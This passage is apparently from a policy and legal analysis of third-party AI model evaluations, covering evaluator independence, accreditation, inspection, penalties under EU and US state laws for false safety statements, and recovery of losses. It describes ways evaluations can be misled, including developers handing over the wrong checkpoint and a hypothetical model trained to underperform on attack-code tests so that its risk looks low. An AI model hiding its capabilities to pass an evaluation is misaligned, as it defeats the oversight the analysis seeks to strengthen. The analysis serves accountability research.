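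Back-checks would also be weaker for AI evaluations than in Gujarat, where a technician could put a second instrument in the same chimney. A second AI evaluator would usually depend on the same developer for the model and might receive the same wrong checkpoint as the first.

Back-checks could still catch many mistakes by evaluators. A second team could look for broken tasks, reread transcripts and check whether the evaluator had followed up on warning signs. An authority could also plant known errors, for example by adding ten tasks with wrong answer keys to a test and counting how many the evaluator found. This would measure fairly directly how well the evaluator recognizes errors, and nobody would need to know the model's true risk.

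The Gujarat results are more directly relevant to evaluators softening their conclusions. There is no evidence that METR falsified anything in its Frontier Risk Report, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had some influence. If dependence on the companies affects what an evaluator chooses to publish, assigning evaluators centrally should reduce that effect.

California's recommendations would copy Gujarat only in part. They suggest considering having the state assign auditors, but also propose a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which implies that companies would still pay them. Who paid might not matter much if the state chose the auditor and set the fee, but a company would keep some influence if it could negotiate the fee or complain until the state sent a different auditor.

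### Would a market of verifiers reward good work?

Randomly assigning evaluators conflicts with a popular idea for regulating AI, letting approved evaluators compete. Gillian Hadfield, a law scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an influential case for this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and a government with few AI experts would only have to supervise them. Hadfield was also one of the four outside experts who advised on California's November recommendations.

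Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, supports a related voluntary model that gives participating developers some protection from liability. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that licensed verifiers could separate technical facts from the political choices about how to respond to them.

Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition would push verifiers towards speed and low cost. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate the packages. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had approved the agencies, but an agency that was too strict lost business at once. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

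The comparison with credit rating agencies fits input data especially well. Staff of the US securities regulator examined the agencies in 2008 and noted that they hadn't tried to verify the loan data behind the mortgage packages they rated. The agencies disclosed this, much as METR disclosed that it hadn't verified OpenAI's assurances. Such disclosures protect careful readers, but many investors saw only the rating.

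Scholl also doubts that customers will demand strict audits. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could be trapped in a fire. A company buying an AI model may prefer one with fewer restrictions, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. His other examples are weaker. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers after the scandal, so losing its reputation can severely hurt a bad auditor's business. Scholl replies that governments have since become reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail, because so few are left. He also notes that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000.

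When disasters are rare, the government won't learn quickly that a verifier is doing badly. Supporters of a market can point out that the government would set the standards and could withdraw a licence, but this works only if it finds out quickly. Suppose a verifier gets ten evaluations a year wrong, and one wrong evaluation in 200 leads to a visible catastrophe. Its first catastrophe would come after 20 years on average. A regulator that judged verifiers only by outcomes would have to renew the verifier's licence many times because the verifier had been lucky.

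Scholl thinks random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier but destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. This seems too pessimistic. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors couldn't compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. California could similarly assign more evaluations to the verifiers that did best in back-checks, so that they would compete to satisfy the state instead of the developer.

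It is hard to decide which evaluator did best because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, whereas Gujarat had a true pollution reading to compare with. If a state rewarded evaluators for agreeing with its own inspectors, it might discourage methods that would expose the inspectors' mistakes. Planting errors avoids some of this problem because the state knows in advance what the evaluator should find, but it can't measure whether an evaluator would invent a better test.

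### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose overseeing auditors through an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An organisation that is good at testing models for cyber risk could be accredited for that without having to understand how a company's board makes decisions. Tiers might also ease the shortage of evaluators by letting new ones start with simpler audits.

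Brundage and colleagues want the programme to be supervised by a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation or otherwise hold auditors accountable, but could change its methods faster than a government department. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good the audits are.

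Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules that go further than those in AB 1405. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

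Evidence from financial auditing supports having an inspector. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors who could expect an inspection with auditors who couldn't. All of them worked outside the United States and audited foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges, but some countries let PCAOB inspectors in while others refused.

The auditors open to inspection did better on several measures. They more often warned that a client might not survive, and they reported more material weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of "earnings management", the use of accounting choices to make profits look the way managers want. Clients don't welcome warnings about their survival or reports of weak controls, so the results suggest that the prospect of inspection made auditors more willing to report bad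 news.

Lamoreaux didn't assign countries at random, and countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ in other ways that affect their audits. His measures are also indirect, because nobody knows exactly which accounts were wrong. Still, clients in both groups of countries generally chose and paid their own auditors, so the difference is hard to explain by payment. Inspection seems to help even when auditors depend on their clients for income.

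### Competence, independence or inspection?

Competence alone did little in Gujarat, but it probably matters more in AI. Measuring smoke is a settled procedure, whereas evaluators are still learning how to tell a valid test from a broken one. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified had no evident reason to approve unfair tasks but still approved many. METR wrongly accepted Anthropic's account of its staff survey, apparently because METR lacked a piece of information. More independence wouldn't have corrected either mistake. An accreditation scheme that required evaluators to find planted errors could reduce mistakes like those of the SWE-bench reviewers, but AB 1405's 500-word description won't.

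Independence matters most when the evaluator knows something that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. Gujarat's auditors were in this position, and so is an evaluator deciding how firmly to object to a redaction. A ban on fees that depend on the result is easy to enforce, but evaluators may still hope the developer will hire them again. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would be a more serious reform.

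Inspection is the best choice if a government can afford only one reform. An inspector can discover that an evaluator lacks skill or toned down a finding before any disaster occurs. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep the necessary documents for ten years. Each year, the agency could draw a random sample of audits and compare every important statement in them with the evidence behind it. If the only evidence was the developer's word, the inspector could ask why the auditor hadn't looked further.

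A developer may sometimes refuse to provide evidence. Annex VII would give the auditor a right to more evidence when that happens, and so would California's November proposals. AB 1405 and SB 813, as signed, require only a description of the gap in the evidence. Without a right to the records, even a skilled, independent and regularly inspected evaluator would have to accept the same assurance that METR accepted from OpenAI.

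## What penalties apply to a developer that supplies wrong information?

If an assurance like that is false, the developer may have broken the law, even if the evaluator knew it couldn't check the claim. The possible penalty depends heavily on who received the false information. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million for a careless answer to the European Commission. In California, a deliberate lie about catastrophic risk carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

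### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two main penalties for wrong information. One is in Article 99(5) (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" given to a notified body or national authority in reply to a request. The fine for a company is up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99(5) doesn't mention fault, so an authority could apparently fine a company for an honest mistake, though it would consider intent and negligence when setting the amount.

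Some notified bodies are private companies, such as TÜV Rheinland, so Article 99(5) can penalize a false statement to a private evaluator. But it only covers replies to requests, so it would rarely apply to a dishonest manufacturer whose certifier asked as few questions as TÜV asked PIP.

Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT answer to the European Commission instead. Article 91 lets it request the documents and information it needs to check whether they comply with the Act. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that took proper care but made an honest mistake should therefore not be fined.

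Article 101's penalty for "incomplete" information partly addresses Buck's worry that companies gain by leaving data out. If the Commission asks for all incidents of a certain kind and a developer reports three out of five, the developer could face a fine even if its account of those three is true. Article 101 also penalizes failing to answer a request and refusing the Commission access to a model.

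### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed almost identical bans on false safety statements. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of SB 315's duties, including the audit requirement, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

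The bans apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. "Catastrophic risk" covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

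In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has an additional duty not to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own safety framework, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

All three states exempt a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest executive who signed an assurance without asking anyone could still expose the company to a penalty, while one who made sensible enquiries and received a wrong answer probably wouldn't. The level of fault required is therefore roughly carelessness. None of the three laws specifies who has to prove that a statement was reasonable.

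Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) gives California's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clauses cover only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, so smaller frontier developers are banned from lying about catastrophic risk but don't face these fines if they do.

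Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the State Assembly.

A $1 million penalty may be too small to make a developer check its data. In the invented example used earlier to compare checkers, a developer could check its data for $200,000, and without a check there was a 10% chance of an error. Suppose California caught every error and always imposed the full $1 million. A developer that skipped the check would expect to pay $100,000, so it would save money by not checking. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations would raise the expected penalty to $300,000 and make the check worthwhile, but only if the state caught at least two errors in three. With the Commission's maximum of €600 million, even a small chance of detection would be enough. (A developer that made several false statements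 might face several state penalties, which would narrow the gap.)

California is unlikely to detect wrong information that reliably. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that SB 53 has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments.

The strictest rule on accuracy covers some of the least important information. Large developers must file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois with their names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Failing to correct false information in the statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day. This rule has no good-faith exception, although one exists for errors about a model's hacking skills.

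### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on developers' own reports.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and if that phrase has its usual accounting meaning, the auditor can't rely on management's written assurances alone on important points.

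The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law. It may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they would make it harder for an auditor to notice that a training log from March contradicts a statement from June.

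The law has no separate penalty for misinforming the auditor. The attorney general would have to use one of the general penalties, and which one fits depends on what the developer did wrong:

- A false statement to the auditor about catastrophic risk or the safety framework would probably violate the ban on false statements, because the ban doesn't name an audience.
- A developer that withheld necessary records has arguably failed to have the audit the law requires. That carries the same maximum penalties, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply.
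- Handing over the wrong checkpoint is harder to classify, because giving someone a file isn't obviously a "statement". An email calling it the version on sale would be.

A developer caught lying to its auditor could also have to publish a report describing the lie. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules it checks, which include the ban on false statements. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the attorney general. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

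### The rules compared

| Rule | Who owes the duty | To whom | Fault required | Maximum penalty | Does it cover a false statement to a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Anyone replying to a request, usually the system's provider | Notified bodies and national authorities | None stated | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Only if the evaluator is a notified body and asked for the information |
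| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No, unless the provider repeats it to the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; penalties only for large ones | No audience named | Carelessness or worse | $1 million per violation | Probably, if it concerns catastrophic risk or the safety framework |
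| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers; penalties only for large ones | No audience named | Carelessness or worse | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Probably, on the same subjects |
| Illinois, SB 315, false statements (from 2027) | Frontier developers; penalties only for large ones | No audience named | Carelessness or worse | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Probably, on the same subjects |
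| Illinois, SB 315, audit access (from 2028) | Large frontier developers | The auditor they hire | None stated | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | It covers withheld records; a false statement falls under the ban in the row above |

### Do the state bans reach voluntary evaluations?

Broadly, the EU's rules punish lies to the state or the public and leave private evaluations to be governed by contract. If OpenAI gave METR a false answer in a voluntary evaluation, neither Article 99(5) nor Article 101 would apply, because METR is neither a notified body nor the Commission.

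The American bans seem to go further, because they prohibit a false "statement" without specifying its audience. Other duties in the same sections require the developer to "publish" something on its website or "transmit" it to an agency, so the legislators named an audience when they wanted one. On this reading, the bans cover a false answer on an evaluator's questionnaire even if nobody else sees it.

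A developer would probably argue that the legislators never meant New York's ban to cover private correspondence. The argument is reasonable because the ban appears under the heading "Transparency requirements", and the law's findings say that mandatory disclosures are needed to give "the government and the public" accurate information. A court could accept it, although the ban's wording better fits a broader reading that includes private correspondence.

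Even on the broader reading, many false statements would fall outside the bans. A false claim about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks probably concerns catastrophic risk, but one about its score on ordinary coding tasks may not, even though an evaluator might use that score to judge more dangerous abilities. A developer in a voluntary evaluation can also avoid the bans by leaving a question blank, since refusing to answer isn't a statement.

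The bans also apply only to frontier developers. They don't penalise a benchmark maker for a broken answer key, or a contractor like Irregular for saying that a network connected to the internet is isolated. New York's law also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. A developer sued after a catastrophe could therefore blame its contractor, but the law wouldn't penalise the contractor for misdescribing the test.

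An attorney general would also have to find out about a private false statement. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it removed the exact wording of its assurance checklist from the public report, so an official reading that report couldn't have compared OpenAI's answers with the facts. The attorney general would most likely hear about a false statement from an employee. Illinois bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling serious safety risks who report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. California also protects whistleblowers, but amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from those protections.

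### An honest but false assurance

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model's hacking skills in March 2027. The developer, a large company, has its head of policy confirm in writing that it hasn't suppressed any relevant capability. She believes this, but it's wrong. Months earlier, as part of a safety experiment, an engineer had trained a checkpoint to do badly at writing attack code, and another team later built the final model from it. The model does poorly on the test, so the evaluator reports that the risk is low.

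If she asked the training team and read its records, and the records didn't mention the experiment, her statement was probably both honest and reasonable. None of the three states could penalise the company for it, even though the evaluator's conclusion would be just as wrong as if she had lied.

If she asked nobody, the statement was still honest but probably not reasonable. Each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total, if the courts agreed that the bans cover private statements.

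Now suppose the engineer tells her about the experiment in April, and the company repeats the assurance in the report it publishes when it releases the model. This is a deliberate lie to the public, so the bans clearly apply. The maximum for this statement is still $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois it could be $3 million if the March statement counts as an earlier violation. None of the states has a higher maximum for deliberate lies, but a court would presumably treat one as more severe when setting the amount.

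If she instead says nothing after April, the legal position is less clear. The state bans do not explicitly require the company to correct an earlier statement, so it might be able to leave the evaluator's mistaken report online. At release, however, New York and Illinois require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. Citing the low result in that summary while knowing why it was low would very likely be misleading.

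The EU could act only if the company repeated the assurance to the Commission in reply to a request. The Commission could fine the company for a mistake only if the company had been careless. The maximum fine would be far higher than all three states' penalties combined.

The penalties also give lawyers a reason to choose weaker wording, such as "We are not aware of any suppressed capability", which in this case would be true until the engineer spoke up. A court might find that statement misleading if the company had deliberately avoided finding out. But an evaluator would do better to ask what the company did to check, because the company then has to describe actual work.

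Excusing a careful developer's mistakes is defensible in a voluntary evaluation, because a developer that could lose millions over any error might refuse to answer questions, and the evaluator would learn less. The argument is weaker for Illinois's compulsory audits, where the developer can't lawfully withhold necessary records. Illinois could have set a stricter standard for statements to auditors without discouraging cooperation much, but it used the same exception for both.

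### The White House accord and consumer protection

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the companies promised to do four things:

- set up internal controls covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats
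- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work
- engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the whole process

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves". Neither Yeni Safak nor Business Standard mentions any duty to give the auditor accurate information.

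A developer that breaks the accord could still face legal action, because a public promise can mislead customers. Section 5 of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. If a developer gave independent evaluators false information and then advertised that they had found its model safe, the FTC could challenge the advertisement as misleading and cite the false information as evidence.

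The FTC has acted against false claims about how well AI products work. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53%. The resulting order requires Workado to have evidence for such claims. The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement of this kind, but it can seek one if the company later breaks the order.

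State consumer law can add to these penalties. New York has long banned deceptive practices, and since 17 February 2026 its attorney general has also been able to challenge "unfair" and "abusive" ones (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026, *Businesses Beware*). Private parties can sue only over deception (Mondaq, *Consumer Protection or Business Protection*).

A lie that harmed only the evaluator would be difficult to challenge as unfair under New York law. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* reports that the state matched the federal definition by deleting a passage that also counted substantial injury to people other than consumers. An evaluator that wasted $500,000 testing the wrong model would probably need to rely on its contract or some other private claim.

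### Enforcement so far

There is hardly any record of these penalties being applied to AI developers. The New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026 but doesn't appear to have announced a penalty for a false safety statement. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and the information requests it made that month don't appear to have led to a fine for a wrong or incomplete answer.

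An older case gives a better idea of how the Commission might proceed. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2017 the Commission found that such matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known. It fined the company €110 million under merger rules that, like Article 101, cover both intentional and negligent errors. Facebook said the errors weren't intentional.

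The false statement came to light because WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. A developer that wrongly denied suppressing a capability might be caught the same way if it later sold a model with that capability restored, but probably not if it used the model only internally.

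## Should the cost of an error be recovered from the party that supplied the data?

A fine goes to the state, so it doesn't repay anyone who lost money because of the wrong information. Repaying them requires recovery, which means making the supplier bear the cost through a contract, a lawsuit or an official order.

### What there is to recover

Suppose a developer connects an evaluator to the wrong checkpoint, the evaluator reports that the model is safe, and the model on sale turns out to be dangerous. Several people could lose money:

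| Loss | Who suffers it first | Most likely route to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | The evaluator, or whoever paid for the evaluation | The contract with the developer |
| A withdrawn approval | The developer, which has to stop selling, and customers who built products on the model | The customers' contracts with the developer |
| A relying party's loss, such as an insurer that charged too little | The relying party | A claim for misrepresentation |
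| Harm to third parties, such as a company that the model hacks | The victim | A negligence claim, followed by contribution between the wrongdoers |

The first loss is fairly small. An AAL-1 audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, so a complete rerun might cost about $450,000. The last loss could reach billions of dollars, and the victims may never have heard of the evaluation.

To recover the cost of an error, a claimant would have to show that correct data would have led to a different decision, such as a delayed release. Seven broken tasks moved METR's estimate for Codex-Max by 28% but did not change its conclusion, so a customer who relied on that conclusion lost nothing because of them. It is often hard to prove that a decision would have been different when the developer could have released the model whatever the evaluator found.

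### Contract, misrepresentation and contribution

The simplest way to recover the cost is through a contract. A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, for example that the checkpoint under test is the version on sale. If it isn't, the developer has broken the contract, and the evaluator normally doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" limits the warranty to what the developer's staff knew, so the evaluator bears the cost of an honest mistake. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, which can include claims that other people bring against the evaluator.

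Usually only the people who signed a contract can sue under it, so a customer who reads the evaluator's report online has to sue for misrepresentation instead. Broadly, the customer must prove that someone made a false statement of fact, deliberately or carelessly, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused the loss. If the evaluator disclosed that it didn't verify the developer's assurances, it is harder for the customer to show that relying on them was reasonable. Leaving something out usually isn't misrepresentation unless it makes another statement misleading or there was a duty to speak, so a developer that leaves a question blank has some protection.

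It is harder to sue over a careless statement than over a lie. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a rubber importer's accounts, which an accounting firm had approved. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim but left open a claim for fraud. It didn't want accountants to face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" for negligence. Many American courts have since allowed negligence claims by a limited group of people who the accountant knew would rely on the work. Publishing an AI evaluation for anyone to read comes close to the situation that worried the court in *Ultramares*.

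Contribution applies when two wrongdoers are liable for the same harm. Suppose a court orders an evaluator to pay a victim $10 million and finds the developer 70% responsible. The evaluator can then claim $7 million from the developer. This works only if the developer is also liable to the victim and can still pay. Many of PIP's victims sued the certifier because PIP had gone bankrupt.

### When the client lied to its auditor

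Contribution concerns what wrongdoers owe each other after paying a victim. A developer might also try to recover its own losses from the evaluator by arguing that a competent evaluator would have found the problem. Courts have decided many similar claims about company accounts.

The leading New York decision is *Kirschner v KPMG LLP* (2010), in which the state's Court of Appeals dealt with two cases involving fraud. In the first, executives of Refco, a brokerage, had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in bad debts. After Refco went bankrupt, a trustee acting for its unpaid creditors sued its accountants, banks and lawyers, among others. In the second, pension funds sued PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) on behalf of the insurer AIG, whose senior officers had allegedly falsified its results. The funds accused PwC of auditing so badly that it missed the fraud, not of taking part in it.

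The court ruled against both sets of claimants under *in pari delicto*, an old doctrine that courts won't settle a dispute between two wrongdoers. It compared a wrongdoing company to an arsonist who burns himself and sues the fire department. Refco and AIG counted as wrongdoers because the law treats what managers do and know in their jobs as the company's own acts and knowledge.

A very narrow exception applies to managers who have "totally abandoned" the company's interests. It covers stealing from the company, but not lying to outsiders in a way that helps the company raise money or survive. It also doesn't cover a manager who lies to earn a bonus if the company gains too. The harm a company suffers when the fraud is exposed doesn't trigger the exception, because otherwise almost every exposed fraud would qualify.

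By the same reasoning, a developer whose staff lied to an evaluator to get a model released on time couldn't recover its losses from the evaluator if the truth came out and sales collapsed. It might be able to sue the evaluator if an engineer had secretly sold access to the model and lied to the evaluator to hide the sale from the developer and everyone else.

The rule is hard on innocent creditors and shareholders, who recover nothing from the auditor through the company's claim. The New York Court of Appeals replied that an accounting firm has innocent owners too, and that a company is better placed than an outsider to control its own managers. This second reason is close to the cheapest-avoider principle. The court also thought the threat of liability already deterred auditors enough, since AIG's shareholders had sued PwC separately and received a settlement of $97.5 million.

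The judges split four to three. The dissenters, quoted in the National Law Review, warned that the decision "effectively immunizes auditors" whenever an insider commits fraud. The PwC settlement suggests that the warning is overstated, because the rule bars claims by the company but not by investors. But investors still have to overcome the limits on misrepresentation claims, which would probably be difficult for someone who merely read an AI evaluation online.

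Other states have been less protective of auditors. New Jersey's highest court decided in 2006 that innocent shareholders could recover from a negligent auditor through the company's claim, with a jury dividing the blame. In 2010, Pennsylvania's highest court kept the bar on claims against a negligent auditor where the client was at least as much at fault, but removed it where the auditor hadn't dealt with the company in good faith. The Pennsylvania rule seems the best model for AI, because an evaluator should be protected from having to compensate a developer that deceived it, unless the evaluator helped hide the deception.

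### When the client was careless

Carelessness by the client has a milder effect. In *National Surety v. Lybrand* (1939), a brokerage's employee had stolen from it and hidden the shortage. The brokerage's insurer paid for the loss and sued the accountants who had missed the shortage. The accountants replied that the brokerage had supervised its own business badly. At the time, a claimant's negligence could defeat an entire claim. But a New York appeals court held that the client's negligence was a defence only if it had contributed to the accountants' failure to do their job and report the truth. People hire auditors partly to catch the results of their own carelessness, so auditors would rarely be liable if they could always use that carelessness as a defence.

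New York replaced the all-or-nothing rule with comparative fault in 1975, so a careless claimant there now recovers less in proportion to its share of the blame. Courts in other states disagree about whether the limit from *Lybrand* still applies. Ohio's Supreme Court rejected it in 1996, so any relevant carelessness by the client can reduce the amount it recovers there.

The difference could matter in AI. A developer that hands over the wrong checkpoint has interfered directly with the test, so its claim against the evaluator would shrink under either rule. If a developer supplies accurate data but has poor internal security, and the evaluator misses this in a security audit, the Ohio rule would let the evaluator blame the developer, but *Lybrand* would not. *Lybrand* seems better here, because finding poor security was the evaluator's job.

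### Who pays when one party can't?

When several parties are liable to a victim, many courts let the victim collect the whole amount from any of them. Under "proportionate liability", each pays only its own share. A 1995 US law applies this rule to most securities fraud defendants who didn't knowingly break the law. It makes exceptions to help small investors and to have the other defendants cover part of what an insolvent one can't pay.

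If a victim lost $10 million and the evaluator was 30% at fault, the evaluator would pay $3 million under proportionate liability. If the developer was bankrupt, the victim would not recover the other $7 million. Under the older rule, the evaluator would owe the full $10 million, and its claim against the developer would be worthless.

Most leading AI developers are far richer than their evaluators, so victims have little reason to claim the whole loss from the evaluator. They are more likely to do so when the developer is a start-up that fails after its model causes harm. Proportionate liability would then protect the evaluator but leave the victim to bear the start-up's unpaid share.

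### Carbon credits and the verifier's duty to replace them

The UN's Clean Development Mechanism put the cost of an error on the verifier. Under this scheme, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a developer could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided by a project in a poorer country, such as a wind farm. The developer supplied the measurements, and an accredited company called a designated operational entity verified them. A UN board then issued the credits, which richer countries could count towards their emissions targets.

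If the board suspended a verifier or withdrew its status, and found serious faults in one of the verifier's reports, it could appoint a second verifier to review the project. If the review showed that the board had issued too many credits, the first verifier had to buy credits equal to the excess and have them cancelled within 30 days. The rule didn't require the project developer to return anything, even if its measurements had caused the error. To recover its costs from the developer, the verifier would have had to rely on their contract.

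The board suspended several large verifiers, including DNV in 2008 and SGS in 2009, but it appears never to have made a verifier replace credits. The rule applied only under several conditions, so a verifier that honestly missed one false measurement would probably have kept its status and owed nothing.

The rule made some sense. The UN board accredited the verifiers and could threaten to remove them, while it had much less power over thousands of projects. Replacing the credits would also have repaired the damage, whoever was to blame. But the cost of a mistake depended on the price of credits. Replacing 100,000 credits would have cost about €2 million in mid-2008 and less than €100,000 at the end of 2012, after the price collapsed.

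AI has no equivalent of a replacement credit, because an evaluator can't buy back a dangerous model that people have already copied or misused. A similar rule could still make an evaluator pay to repeat a faulty test, but there is little reason to excuse a developer from paying if it supplied the false data.

### The case for making the supplier pay

The supplier usually knows most about the data and can correct it most cheaply. It also benefits from a reassuring evaluation, which helps it release a model sooner and win customers. If a developer had to pay for the harm caused by a wrong result, it would have a financial reason to check with the training team before signing an assurance.

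Recovery can also be more precise than a fine because the amount rises with the loss. California's maximum penalty is $1 million whether a careless statement caused no damage or $50 million in damage.

### The case against full recovery

If the supplier always paid the full cost of an error, an evaluator would lose no money by missing one and would have less reason to look. The New York Court of Appeals quoted the reverse argument, that owners will take less care to hire honest managers if they can shift the whole cost of a fraud to the auditor.

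Splitting the loss between the developer and the evaluator can give both a reason to check, but the range of shares that does so may be narrow. In the invented example used earlier to compare checkers, an undetected error cost $50 million, and the total cost was lowest when both checked. If the developer had already checked, the evaluator's $1 million check would avoid another $1.6 million in expected losses, so the evaluator would save money by checking only if it bore more than 62.5% of the losses. If the evaluator had already checked, the developer's $200,000 check would avoid another $600,000, so the developer would have to bear more than a third. Both would check only if the evaluator's share were between 62.5% and 66.7%, and the evaluator would then lose over $31 million from a single undetected error.

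A duty to check works better than a fixed split of the loss. If each party is liable only when it skipped a check that a competent party would have made, both can face liability for the full loss, while a careful evaluator owes nothing. But the prospect of liability has little effect on a small nonprofit that would go bankrupt long before paying $31 million. For such an evaluator, inspection is likely to do more good.

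Full recovery could also make suppliers disclose less. If any mistake in OpenAI's lists of internal incidents could lead to a claim for millions, its lawyers would have good reason to stop the company from sharing the lists with METR. As with fines, this objection is weaker where the law compels disclosure.

Benchmark makers have the best case for protection from liability. An academic group that publishes a set of test questions for free earns nothing when a developer uses them in a safety decision, and it may not even know about it. Open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties for this reason. If a broken answer key could cost the group $10 million, it would be sensible to publish nothing. An evaluator chooses its benchmark and can read the failed runs, so it is fairer to expect the evaluator to check that the questions suit the purpose.

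### A graded rule

These objections mostly concern honest mistakes and carelessness. Hardly anyone would defend letting a supplier keep the benefit of a lie. A graded rule would therefore require suppliers to correct honest errors, share the cost of careless ones and pay the full cost of deception.

For example, an evaluator earns $450,000 for testing a model. The developer supplies the wrong checkpoint, the evaluator reports a low risk, and a customer who relied on the report loses $10 million.

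| What happened | Developer pays | Evaluator pays | Customer is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: a software fault changed the version label, and both parties had made reasonable checks | $450,000 for a new test | $0 | $10 million |
| Carelessness: the developer never checked the label, and the evaluator ignored a mismatch in its own records | $7 million (70%) | $3 million (30%) | $0 |
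| Deception: the developer swapped the checkpoint on purpose, and the evaluator had no warning | $10 million, plus $450,000 for the wasted test | $0 | $0 |

If the developer was careless but the evaluator did its job properly, the developer would pay the whole $10 million.

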